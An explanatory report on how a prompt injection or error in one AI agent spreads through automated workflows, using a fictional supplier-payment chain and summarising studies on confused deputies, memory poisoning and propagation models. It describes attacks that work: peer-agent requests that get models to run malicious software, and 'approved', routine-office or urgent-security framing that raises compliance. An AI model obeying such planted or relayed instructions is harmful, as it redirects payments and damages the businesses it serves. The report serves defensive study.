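# Containment of automated AI workflows: how trust in agent output spreads a compromise, and what can limit or undo it

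## What automated AI workflows are and what containing a compromise means

An automated AI workflow is a chain or network of AI agents and ordinary programs in which one's output becomes another's input without a person passing it on. An AI agent is an AI model with software that lets it read inputs, use tools and take actions towards a goal. A company might run an agent that reads incoming mail, a database agent that works from the mail agent's notes, and a payment program that acts on the database. Because nobody reads the notes before the database agent uses them, the company saves a lot of labour, but a mistake or an attack at the mail agent can lead to a wrong payment from the company's bank account.

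### The parts of a workflow

The model inside an agent is usually a large language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and replies to text with text. On its own, it changes nothing in the world. Developers turn a model into an agent by adding tools, outside data sources, memory and a way of planning, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other government agencies.

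A tool is any program that the agent can call, such as a web search, an email client or a bank's payment interface. Whatever the tool returns is added to the text the model reads. Memory is a store that the agent consults in later tasks. When several agents read and write the same store, it is shared memory, and an ordinary company database can serve as one even if it wasn't built for agents. Many workflows also have an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides a job, gives the pieces to other agents and assembles what they return. Some agents create sub-agents, so the list of participants can change while a job is running.

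These parts pass output to each other in more than one way. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, distinguishes direct messages from written records, which can bring an influence back long after the original exchange has ended. It also counts the transfer of authority as a handover, as when one agent's approval causes another to use a password or payment right that the approving agent does not hold.

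A downstream process is any agent, program, database or organisation that uses an agent's output. In this report, "trusting" the output means only acting on it without checking it against an independent source.

### A supplier-payment workflow

A fictional company shows how the parts fit together. It pays its suppliers through five agents:

- Agent A reads 60 supplier messages an hour. Six of them announce new bank details, and for each of these A writes a note with the supplier's name and the new account number.
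- Agent B copies the notes into the supplier register.
- Agent C approves invoices if they match the register.
- Agent D pays the approved invoices.
- Agent E writes reports for the company's lenders, using the register and the payment records.

A message arrives with an extra paragraph in its attachment. The paragraph contains an instruction for any software that reads it to replace certain suppliers' account numbers with another number, and to keep doing so. Agent A follows the instruction. From then on, three of the six bank-detail changes that A passes on each hour are false. Each false record leads to two payments and one report to an outside lender.

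How much the company has to deal with depends on the detection delay, the time between the first corrupted output and the moment someone or something acts on the discovery. If the payments and reports follow promptly on the records, the count runs like this:

| Detection delay | False records | Payments to wrong accounts | Reports with false content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 hours | 12 | 24 | 12 |
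| 8 hours | 24 | 48 | 24 |

A delay of *t* hours results in 3*t* false records, 6*t* payments and 3*t* reports. That is 12*t* items in total, or 96 after eight hours. A sixth agent that used each false record once, say to prepare tax forms, would add another 3*t* items.

Most of A's work during those eight hours is still correct. It handles 57 of every 60 messages properly, and the register gains 24 genuine changes of bank details alongside the 24 false ones, so the company can't simply throw the day's work away. The records are in a database that the company controls, while the payments and reports are external effects, meaning changes in a system or in a person's knowledge that are outside the workflow's control.

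### Attacks and honest errors

The paragraph in the attachment is a prompt injection, meaning text planted in material an agent reads, which the agent then follows as if it were an instruction. This can work because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is supposed to process as one run of text, with no reliable barrier between them. The attacker only needs a way to get text in front of the agent, not a password or access to the company's computers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of a phishing email that gets a mail-monitoring agent to download malware, and note that a web search can also bring in hostile text.

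In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, put prompt injection at the top of its list for language-model applications for the third year running. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that there are still relatively few recorded incidents.

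The same damage can happen without an attacker. If A misreads a blurred digit in a scanned letter, B still receives a supplier's name and a well-formed account number from the usual sender, just as it would after an injection, and C and D continue from there. The note contains A's conclusion but not how A reached it. Unless someone has added a record of where the number came from, B can't tell from the note whether the number is forged, misread or correct.

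Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, a security company's lesson for software developers, describes an honest error of this kind on an imagined cloud-computing platform. A software update changes the units in which one service reports processor use, so servers running at 30% to 80% of capacity appear to be running at 3% to 8%. A planning agent concludes that the company has far too many servers and stores that conclusion in its long-term memory. The company automatically approves the agent's proposal to cut capacity because it is classed as a "low-risk efficiency optimization". A deployment agent makes the cuts without rechecking the figures, and a security agent looks for broken rules and finds none. Hours later, customers' applications begin to fail, even though every agent did its own job correctly on the information it had.

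It is an illustration, not a measured case, but the mechanism requires nothing unusual. A single chain of events can also involve both an error and an attack. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a small flaw in an orchestrator overloads a system, and the strained agents start inventing results that others accept as true. One of them then picks a malicious tool whose instructions compromise another agent.

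Whether the cause is an error or an attack still affects what the company does next. An attacker chooses the target, can word the false output to pass the checks, and may try again when the first route closes, whereas an error such as a unit mismatch will not adapt to the repair. But the first hour's work to stop the spread is much the same in both cases, and waiting to learn the cause before starting would be a poor plan. "Compromise" therefore means a state in which either an attacker's input or a serious error treated as fact determines what an agent outputs.

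### Containment, removal and recovery

Containment means keeping a compromise from reaching more processes or causing more actions. Removal means getting rid of its source, and recovery means repairing the damage it has already done. In the supplier workflow, the company can do any one of these without doing the others.

Suppose an engineer deletes the injected instruction from A at the end of the eighth hour. A is now clean, so removal is complete, but the register still holds 24 false account numbers, and the next invoice from any of those suppliers will send more money to the attacker. If the engineer instead corrects all 24 records and leaves A alone, three new false ones arrive within the hour. If the engineer suspends B and D, the compromise is contained as far as new records and payments go, but A remains compromised and the 48 payments remain paid. The suspension also stops every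 legitimate payment, and hurried containment usually disrupts legitimate work in this way.

Yang and colleagues define containment failure in a way that fits this case well. Containment has failed once adversarial influence has left the principal or context where it first entered and "remains effective elsewhere". A principal is any separately addressable participant, such as one of the five agents. Both conditions must be met, so if B received the false number and rejected it, containment would have held, because the influence would have left A without being effective anywhere else. Once the number is in the register and C approves an invoice against it, both conditions are met.

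The attacker's text does not have to travel either. D never sees the paragraph in the attachment, but an approved invoice and an account number are enough to spread the compromise to it. Spread depends on adoption, which means that a downstream agent uses a false claim as a premise and does not merely repeat the words. The survey's definition leaves out honest errors because it covers only adversarial influence, but the same two conditions apply to a misread digit.

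Snyk's cloud platform shows why recovery has to cover more than the visible damage. Putting the servers back would restore service, but the planning agent's memory would still contain several entries that record the cuts as a success, so the agent would propose them again on its next cycle. Yang and colleagues find that researchers have studied recovery much less than spread, especially where memories, files, delegated powers or sub-agents survive the original compromise. They ask anyone making a complete claim for a defence to state what the defence can still contain, revoke, roll back or repair after prevention fails, and how the system would confirm that the repair worked.

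### Cascading failures as a category of risk

In version 0.8 of its scoring system for agent risks, OWASP defines an agent cascading failure as a security compromise in one AI agent that affects multiple systems and connected online applications, "expanding the impact beyond the point of compromise". Snyk explains that a poisoned memory or forged message belongs to another category until it spreads beyond where it began.

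OWASP's definition starts from a security compromise, but the list of dangers beneath it is broader. The list includes hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as true) that one agent generates and others accept as legitimate input. OWASP says these can arise by accident or by an attacker's design. The list also includes agents that each follow safe and valid instructions and do damage only in combination. Together, the definition and the list cover roughly what "compromise" means above, plus some cases in which no single agent has gone wrong.

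OWASP also says that the eventual impact can be "exponentially larger" than the initial compromise. In the supplier example, the damage grows linearly, by 12 items an hour. Faster growth needs some kind of feedback, as in an OWASP scenario where a customer-service agent passes corrupted data to agents handling loans and fraud checks. Their validation fails, they treat the failure as temporary and try again, and the repeated attempts overwhelm the core systems until fraudulent transactions get through. Engineers have long used circuit breakers, which cut a connection after repeated failures, to stop such loops. Whether a workflow behaves like the supplier example or the loan example depends on how its builders connected it.

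It is hard to say how often any of this happens. OWASP's list of ten agent risks, released in December 2025, includes cascading failures as a separate risk, ASI08. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which announced the list, describes the risks as "not theoretical" and names an incident or exploit for six of the ten, but not for cascading failures.

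### The agencies' advice, and the question it raises

Governments have nonetheless begun to plan for the problem. The May 2026 guidance comes from the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and from two US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency. One of its scenarios resembles the supplier workflow. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to that agent and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. Security engineers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy. The logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions, which delays discovery.

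The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Paying suppliers is unlikely to qualify as low-risk. The agencies also say that, until security practices and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should plan by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

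This advice comes from experienced defenders and rests on scenarios rather than measurements. The agencies themselves say that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate the security of agents reliably. The advice reflects a view that many people in the field share, that a compromise of an agent becomes steadily harder to stop as one process after another trusts its output.

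That view is partly simple arithmetic, because each added process that uses a false record, as the tax-form agent would, creates more items to repair. But it doesn't necessarily make the compromise harder to stop. Every false number in the supplier workflow passes through B, so blocking B in the first hour would stop new ones from reaching the register whether two agents or twenty depended on it. An added process might also check what it receives and so catch the fraud earlier. Yang and colleagues warn that the same design can raise risk in one setting and lower it in another, and that a failure in a system of several agents does not by itself show that the links between them caused it. To show that, a researcher has to compare the system with and without the link. The question for the evidence is whether each trusting process really makes a compromise harder to stop, or mostly adds to the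 repair work when the compromise is discovered late.

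## How downstream processes come to trust an agent's output

Downstream processes at the supplier-payment company came to trust agent A's output through the connections people built between them, though nobody decided that A was reliable enough to redirect money. An engineer connected A's notes to B because B needed them, and someone else had C compare invoices with the register because that was the register's purpose. Output can reach a downstream process as text that the next agent reads, as an entry in a shared store, as a report that something was approved, through inherited or delegated credentials, or as a file or record that ordinary software acts on. The false account number passes through all five routes before the money reaches the attacker's bank.

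### Text in the next agent's context

A language model's context is the text it works from at a given moment. When B starts work on a note from A, B's context holds the company's instructions, a description of B's tools and the note, with no reliable barrier between them. B may follow a sentence in the note such as "skip the usual confirmation for this supplier" even if the company puts markers around the note and tells B that nothing between them is an instruction, because the markers are only more text.

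Even when the note contains no instruction, B has to trust A for much of what it says. B can check that the supplier exists and that the account number has the right number of digits, but it can't see the attachment or what A did with it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) examines a simple report of this kind, in which an agent tells its user that there are three emails from Alice about a deadline. The user assumes that the agent called the email program, that the program returned three messages, and that "about a deadline" describes them fairly. Any of these can be false while the others are true. Agent A opened a real message, and only its account of the contents was wrong.

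Handovers can also make a suspicious request look routine. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of 30 harmful tasks, one worded bluntly and the other as routine office work. For example, a transfer to an attacker became a vendor payment against an invoice. The researchers gave both versions to small models from four companies and added 84 tasks adapted from published test sets. The routine wording raised compliance by 16 percentage points for the GPT and Gemini models and by 24 for DeepSeek, while Claude's rate hardly changed.

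The researchers wrote the disguised versions themselves, so the result doesn't show how often an agent would produce one while summarising. People also didn't check that each disguised version kept its harmful purpose, and some models may have complied because the text no longer read as harmful. A downstream agent faces much the same problem, since a malicious request to pay an invoice may contain no sign of harm.

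### Shared memory and databases

B copies the number into the supplier register, and C reads it there, perhaps days later. The register has columns only for the supplier, the account and the date of the last change. C therefore sees the number without A's note, the message behind it, or any other provenance, the record of which source and earlier outputs it came from.

C does check each invoice against the register. This would catch a forged invoice but not a forged register entry, because C uses the register as its reference. With a forged entry in the register, an invoice showing the supplier's genuine account number would look fraudulent.

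Honest agents lose information in the same way. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company whose agents pass a sales deal from a meeting transcript to a summary, a customer database, a forecast and finally an email to the customer. In the transcript, a finance manager personally leans towards an 18% discount, which the pricing committee has not approved. Across 150 runs with ten recent models, 38 of the emails misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

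In the same study, only 3 of 146 first summaries got the approval status wrong, but 137 misstated how firm the information was. In the customer database, 43 of 150 entries had the wrong approval status, and this error began most often in the status field, possibly because the field has no good value for "one manager likes the idea" and the next agent picks the nearest one. Wrong information appeared at a handover in 96 cases, and later steps caught it in 60 of them before it reached the customer.

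An agent's memory can preserve a claim for much longer. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a hostile document from a routine web search can alter an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated task weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either point. In another attack in the survey, the attacker plants false entries using only queries to the agent, with a reported success rate of 98.2%. That rate is for planting the entries, which do harm only if the agent later retrieves them and acts on them.

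### Approvals passed on as statements

When C finishes, it tells D that the invoice is approved. D can confirm that the approval came from C and that the invoice number and amount agree. It can't see what C compared, and it can't tell from the word "approved" whether C confirmed the account number with the supplier or merely found the same number in two places. A person in accounts who received the same message might know that C never phones anyone, but D has only the message to go on.

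Liu and colleagues tested whether telling an agent that a task had been approved made it more likely to comply with harmful tasks. In their workflow, a planner wrote out the steps of a task and an executor was supposed to carry them out. Some executors received the steps as an ordinary message, while others had instructions stating that the planner had "validated and approved" the task. When the planner and executor came from different companies, the approval wording raised compliance with harmful tasks by 11 points for Gemini and 16 for DeepSeek, made almost no difference for GPT, and lowered compliance by 17 points for Claude. None of these four differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

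The pattern was stronger when the same model served as planner and executor. Approval then raised compliance by 18 to 23 points for GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, and those increases did remain significant after the correction. Approval again slightly lowered Claude's compliance.

The researchers also removed most of the effect by changing one sentence. When it told the executor to evaluate the task independently, compliance fell from 60.0% to 13.3% for GPT and to 23.3% for DeepSeek. At least in this setting, the executor's trust came largely from a sentence that a designer had chosen to write. The executors only produced text and had no tools, and the AI model that scored their answers counted more of them as compliant than two other scoring models did. The differences between conditions therefore deserve more weight than the rates themselves.

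### Credentials and the confused deputy

Agent A can read mail and write notes but cannot access the bank account. D can, so an attacker who can influence only A needs D to use its own rights on the attacker's behalf. D would then be a confused deputy, like the procurement agent in the agencies' scenario. The idea goes back to an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

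Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run, at the company Tymshare. The compiler kept statistics about its own use in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging information. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

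The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission. Hardy explains that the compiler worked with both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to specify which one it was using for each file. Checking for the billing file by name would not have protected the other sensitive files in the same directory. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not give it one for the billing file without already having one.

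AI agents receive authority in two main ways. A sub-agent may inherit the passwords and access rights of the agent that created it, or an agent may delegate a task to another agent that has its own rights. In both cases, the software guarding the resource usually identifies only the last agent in the chain. D is allowed to make payments, so the bank's interface accepts D's request, and nothing in the request shows its content came from an attachment. Yang and colleagues call the general failure a "loss of origin, purpose, or scope along the delegation chain".

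Ma and colleagues tested a version of it in which a user asked one agent for information, and that agent passed the request to a specialist agent with access to restricted records. In 70 of 90 runs, restricted information reached a user who was not entitled to it. The specialist had a channel for asking what the user was allowed to see, but never used it for that purpose. The first agent forwarded 70 of the specialist's 73 improper disclosures. In one set of 30 runs, the models never revealed salaries but gave out performance ratings in 21, so they seem to have judged how sensitive the information was rather than checked the user's permissions.

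The researchers then changed the workflow so that the user's permissions travelled with the request. In 20 new runs with one model, no restricted information leaked, and the user still received an answer every time.

That repair would help the supplier-payment company less. It works when the original requester has no right to the result, as with the Tymshare user and the billing file. But the company wants D to pay its suppliers when invoices fall due, and a legitimate employee may have started the payment run. Every permission in the chain could be correct and the money would still go to the wrong account, because the payment relies on a false fact.

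### Files, flags and records

In the last step, D produces a payment instruction, and the bank's software, which uses no language model, checks its format, the available balance and perhaps a daily limit before sending the money. The software doesn't interpret sentences, so prompt injection doesn't work on it, but it also has no way to detect anything unusual. If the rule is to pay whatever carries the "approved" flag, the software will do so even when 48 of the accounts are wrong.

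Programmers wrote much of this software when a person or another conventional program set the flag, and the flag stood for whatever checking that person or program did. When an agent takes over the job, the flag looks the same to every program that reads it, although the process behind it has changed. The payment software can therefore start relying on an agent without anyone altering its code.

A skill is a package of instructions, often with small programs, that a user installs to teach an agent a new task. According to *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026), the agent framework OpenClaw has a setting that automatically trusts the programs in an installed skill, so they run without asking the user. The study also reports that frameworks that check where a skill came from use that information to grant trust, not to refuse it.

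The compromise can also spread outside the company. Agent E's reports go to lenders, whose own systems may read the figures into a credit file. A lender can check that the report came from its customer, but it can't see the register or the message that corrupted it.

### Requests from peer agents

Several of these routes depend on how an agent treats a request from another agent. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Dark Side of LLMs* with 18 models that were current in July 2025 and are now well behind the best. They tried to get each model to run malicious software on a test machine, delivering the request in three ways: directly from a user, hidden in a document that the agent retrieved, and through a second agent that had read such a document and passed the task on. They used six versions of the request, with up to three attempts each, and counted a model as vulnerable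 if any attempt succeeded.

In the latest version of the study, all 18 models were vulnerable to a peer agent's request. That headline is less informative than it looks, because 17 were also vulnerable to the direct request and one success in as many as 18 attempts was enough. The study's detailed tables allow a finer count, of how many pairings of a model with a version of the request led to success:

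| How the request arrived | Vulnerable models (of 18) | Successful pairings (of 108) |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from a user | 17 (94.4%) | 80 (74%) |
| In a retrieved document | 15 (83.3%) | 63 (58%) |
| From a peer agent | 18 (100%) | 88 (81%) |

By this count, models complied on average slightly more often when the request came from a peer than when it came directly from a user, and much more often than when it was in a document. Individual models differed widely. Claude 4 Opus carried out two of the six versions when a user sent them, one when they were in a document and five when they came from a peer. Llama 4 refused all the direct and document versions but carried out four of the six from a peer. Several weaker models carried out nearly all the versions by every route.

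Lupinacci and colleagues attribute the difference to trust between agents, which is probably part of the explanation. But the receiving agent's circumstances also differed in other ways. Its instructions told it that other agents would call on it for specific operations, and the request reached it without the pushy language used in the other versions. Some models may have refused the user because that language was a warning sign, then complied with the peer because it was gone. The result is the same for the company that owns the machine, since the first agent had in effect removed that language before passing the attack on.

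The receiving agent's capabilities mattered at least as much as who sent the request. When three models repeated the peer test with a tool meant only for a simple network check, none ran the malicious software, because each took the one network address it needed from the request and ignored the rest. When the tool had an option that could start other programs, all three ran the malicious software.

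Newer models still have this problem, though they were tested differently. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator divides work among four sub-agents, one of which has a risky goal. They ran the tasks on 16 systems, with orchestrator models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. When another sub-agent's evidence contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrator still acted on that advice in 72.0% of cases on average, with a range of 48% to 100% across systems.

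Contradiction was also fairly rare. When orchestrators could choose how many sub-agents to consult, 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence against any answer. Every task included a bad sub-agent by design, so the results describe how orchestrators settle such conflicts but don't estimate how often a company would meet one.

### Why designers accept the trust

Despite results like these, a company may let one agent act on another's output because having people check it is expensive. Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes to open a supplier's message, compare it with A's note and confirm it with the sender. At 60 messages an hour, the company would need ten clerks to check A and more to check B and C, which would cost more than leaving the work with people.

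Agents can do the checking instead, but this also takes time, and a second check adds little if the checker sees the same incomplete evidence. Mao and colleagues forced a check before any change to the workspace, using one orchestrator model in three harnesses (the software that runs an agent's tools and passes its messages). The average time per task rose from 153 to 341 seconds in one harness, from 285 to 370 in another and from 132 to 187 in the third. Orchestrators noticed risks more often in two of the three, but the score for harm at the end of the task barely changed in any of them.

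Using a checker from a different model family also helps. In the same study, the orchestrator still preferred the risky answer in 24.0% of tasks after a correction from a model in its own family, compared with 3.3% after a correction from a model in another family. A company that has bought all its agents from one supplier may therefore get little independence from rechecking.

Trust also has immediate benefits. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) describes earlier work on a "Trust-Vulnerability Paradox", in which more trust between agents makes them more successful at their tasks but also makes them expose more than they should and drift beyond their authority. The designer soon sees the higher success rate, but may not see the other effects until someone exploits them.

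### Trusting the sender and trusting the statement

Cooperation requires some trust. A workflow in which B believed nothing from A would be pointless, just as an accounts department could not function if each employee repeated the work of the last. But trusting that A sent a message is different from trusting its contents. B can correctly identify a note as coming from A even though the account number in it belongs to a thief. Passwords and digital signatures don't prevent this, because they keep out impostors and the note really did come from A.

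Proof of identity can even make matters worse if agents treat it as a reason to believe what they are told. Mao and colleagues tested attestation, in which the system proves to the orchestrator that each sub-agent's displayed identity is genuine. The harm score rose from 17.6 to 24.1 in one harness, from 20.6 to 23.4 in another, and negligibly in the third. When the researchers only reversed the labels showing which sub-agents belonged to the orchestrator's own model family, the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the risky answer rose from 25.9% to 74.6%.

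Ma and colleagues found a similar effect with human rank. A reviewing agent had to establish the cause of an incident, and a simulated colleague wrongly blamed an outside vendor. The agent's public report repeated the false accusation in 1.7% of runs when the colleague was an intern and in 20.0% when the colleague was a vice-president with power over the reviewer. With the vice-president, the agent also opened fewer of the records that could have settled the question, relying partly on the sender's rank instead of the evidence.

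The company can treat the two questions separately and still keep most of its trust in A. It can let B act on the 54 messages an hour that do not contain new bank details, and require outside confirmation for the six that do, for example by calling the supplier on a number that was on file before the message arrived. At ten minutes a call, this takes one clerk, whereas checking all 60 messages would take ten. But someone has to know in advance which claims need a call. Bank details are an easy case, but the planning agent on Snyk's imagined cloud platform did its damage with a proposal that the company there had classed as low-risk.

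## How a compromise spreads from agent to agent

A false claim that nobody marks for checking may stop at the next agent or reach every process in the workflow. How far it spreads depends on how readily agents adopt it, how often they later drop it, and which agents' output each one reads. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines these factors in a small mathematical model and reports tests in which false claims were planted in workflows built with six agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to connect agents. The model's condition for when an error will grow makes sense for agents that keep exchanging messages, but it gives the wrong answer for one-way workflows such as the supplier-payment company's.

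### The adoption model

The model follows a single false claim through a workflow that runs in rounds. It has four ingredients:

- A is a table of who reads whom. Its entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i's context includes agent j's output, and 0 otherwise.
- sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t.
- β, the transmission probability, is the chance that one corrupted source makes a reader adopt the claim in the next round.
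- δ, the correction probability, is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round because it forgets it, corrects itself or checks an outside source.

Suppose that an agent reads three corrupted sources and that β is 0.5. It resists the first with probability 0.5, and it resists all three with probability 0.5³, or 0.125. The chance that it adopts the claim is therefore 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. If agent j is only possibly corrupted, its chance of persuading a reader shrinks from β to β·sⱼ(t). Multiplying the chances of resisting every source and subtracting the product from 1 gives the probability of new adoption:

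fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β·aᵢⱼ·sⱼ(t))

The update rule adds the agents that keep the claim to those that newly adopt it:

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)·sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·fᵢ(t)

The multiplication assumes that each source persuades independently of the others. At the supplier-payment company, three agents that had all taken an account number from the register would be repeating one claim. A reader that rejected the claim once might reject it every time, which would leave the probability of adoption closer to 0.5 than to 0.875. Repetition might also make the claim more convincing. The model cannot represent either effect.

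Xie and colleagues use the rule to work out when a small error will grow. At the start, hardly any agent has adopted the claim, so 1 − sᵢ(t) is close to 1. The chance that at least one of several unlikely attempts succeeds is also close to the sum of their separate chances. For three attempts at 0.5% each, the exact figure is 1.4925% and the sum is 1.5%. New adoption is then roughly β times the sum of the sources' probabilities. If every agent reads k others and all have the same small probability s, the next round's probability is

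(1 − δ)·s + β·k·s = (1 − δ + βk)·s

The error grows if the factor in brackets is greater than 1, which means that βk > δ. In most workflows, some agents read more sources than others, so the spectral radius of A, written ρ(A), replaces k. It is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of A, or roughly the factor by which each round of sharing multiplies a small disturbance in the long run. The general condition for early growth is βρ(A) > δ.

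Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 to a group of five agents. When all five read each other, ρ(A) is 4 and βρ(A) is 1.48, far above δ. If an operator isolated one agent, the remaining four would have ρ(A) = 3 and βρ(A) = 1.11, so the probability of adoption would still roughly double each round until few agents remained to persuade. To prevent growth among all five by making them more sceptical, the operator would have to push β below 0.025 ÷ 4, or one success in 160 attempts.

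### One-way chains and loops

In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the output of the agent before it. An error moves along the chain and off the end, so ρ(A), the long-run factor by which sharing multiplies errors, is 0. The condition for growth therefore never holds, however readily the agents accept errors. But if each handover happens once, an error that starts with the first agent still reaches the last with probability β^L, where L is the number of handovers. With β = 0.92 and four handovers, that probability is 0.72.

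Xie and colleagues do represent chains this way. The appendix to their study defines one as five agents joined by four one-way links, and their own measurements contradict the condition:

| Arrangement of five agents | ρ(A) | β | δ | βρ(A) | Agents carrying the error after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92.0% |
| Star (a hub exchanging messages with four workers) | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.34 | 100% |
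| Fully connected | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98.2% |

The condition correctly predicts that the error would eventually fade from the chain, because nothing can reinfect the first agent. But the experiment lasted only five rounds, and at δ = 0.005 the first agent's probability of holding the error takes about 138 rounds to halve.

The close fit between model and data is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Xie and colleagues adjusted two numbers to match four points on each curve. They planted a random codeword and counted an agent as infected if the codeword appeared in its output, so an agent could count as infected without adopting what it repeated.

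Even in workflows with loops, the condition gives little indication of how far an error will spread. For a table of ones and zeros, ρ(A) is 0 if the workflow has no loop and at least 1 if it has one. β was at least 0.22 and δ at most 0.10 in all the undefended workflows that Xie and colleagues fitted, so any workflow with a loop satisfied the condition. In a star workflow built with the framework CrewAI, the left side was about 0.38 and the right side 0.02, yet the planted claims reached the final product in only 42.2% of runs. The condition still predicted growth after the researchers added a defence that screens messages, but coverage ended at 4% to 18%. They describe their indicator as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk, which seems right.

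Loops between agents can keep an error spreading. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) models two classes of agents. A corrupted agent would corrupt, on average, fewer than one other agent in its own class, so an error confined to one class would die out. But each class also passes errors to the other, which raises the combined reproduction factor to 1.092, just above the threshold of 1 for sustained spread. Isolating the agents from outside material and limiting what they store reduces the factor to 0.381. These figures depend on assumed inputs, but the mechanism is general.

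At the supplier-payment company, adding a trusting tax-form agent would only add repair work, because none of the existing agents reads the forms. Adding another trusting agent that tidies the register by comparing it with past payments would make the compromise harder to remove. If an engineer corrected a false account number, this agent would put the false one back because recent payments went to it.

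### Counting what an error can reach

For a workflow without loops, it is better to start by counting the processes that can receive the error. A false number that starts at agent A can reach B, C, D and E, and through them the bank and the lenders. One that starts at D can reach only the bank, E and the lenders. An engineer can make this count from the connections alone, without estimating β. The count is especially useful when the readers are conventional programs, because they act on any well-formed record, which makes β effectively 1. The spectral radius becomes useful for judging whether an error will sustain itself when agents exchange messages for many rounds.

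The number of reachable processes is an upper limit on how many a failure can affect, because later steps can still stop it, as Ma and colleagues point out. In their simulated company, work also did not always follow the planned route. In 149 of 240 runs of one task, the workflow routed a contract around the reviewer that had the relevant company policy. Engineers therefore need the logs as well as the design to see which route the work took.

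Estimating where an error will probably spread, and not just where it could, requires following the paths between agents. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, treat every call to an agent as a separate step, so a loop that runs three times becomes three steps in a row and every path through the resulting one-way graph ends. They measure how strongly each agent's output changes when its input contains an error, multiply these responses along each path, and add the products. This works for both chains and loops and needs no assumption about the long run. Across test conditions, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct estimate that ignored the intermediate steps. The method is thus good at ranking workflows by vulnerability but less reliable at predicting the size of the effect.

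Measuring each handover separately reveals differences that a single β would hide. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, altered 346 figures in the first output of a four-agent chain that turned company filings into financial reports. With no checks in place, 60.7% of the false figures survived to the end. The share present at each stage implies that the analyst agent passed on about 95% of the false figures it received, the writer 71% and the reviewer 92%. The writer may have passed on the smallest share simply because a short narrative has room for fewer numbers.

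Even when each check has its own escape rate (the share of errors it misses), multiplying the rates does not always predict how many errors survive. When Singh and Pawar put a check at every handover, the product of the escape rates was 10.6%, but 16.2% of the false figures survived. *Maat* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' handovers, treats such products only as a guide to intuition, because agents reuse what earlier agents wrote and their failures are not independent.

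### Planted claims in six frameworks

To study adoption in more realistic work, Xie and colleagues built workflows of three or four agents and gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. This time, they counted an agent as infected only if it carried the claim forward or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks (MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and CAMEL), every agent became infected in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents became infected, with wide variation between runs.

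In the chains, the claim passed from one agent to the next, while in the fully connected groups it spread in at most three steps. Some workflows included a reviewer or a quality tester, but these did not reliably stop the spread. However, the researchers had put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions, which an agent has most reason to obey and an outside attacker could rarely alter.

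In a second experiment, the researchers acted as outsiders, inserting one message into each run and checking whether its false claim reached the final product. They did 60 runs for each combination of framework, task type and wording. When the message stated the claim plainly, the claim reached the final product in few or no runs for most combinations. The highest rate was 46.7%, in MetaGPT on multi-step mathematics problems.

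The researchers then presented the same kind of claim as company policy or as an urgent security matter. Outside CrewAI, the policy version succeeded in 85% to 100% of runs and the security version in 76.7% to 100%. In CrewAI, success rates ranged from 31.7% to 51.7%.

The agents and their connections stayed the same, so wording alone took the claim from almost always failing to almost always succeeding. Whether a claim spreads therefore depends at least as much on the claim as on the workflow. Results also differed between two frameworks with the same layout, a star of four agents. The well-framed claims nearly always succeeded in LangGraph but failed more often than not in CrewAI, perhaps because the two frameworks route and reuse messages differently.

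An honest error, such as agent A's misread digit, usually needs no such dressing up, because it already looks routine.

### Where the error enters

Xie and colleagues also compared points of entry in the star workflows. An error planted in the coordinating agent, or hub, infected 100% of the workflow in both LangGraph and CrewAI. When they planted it in a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

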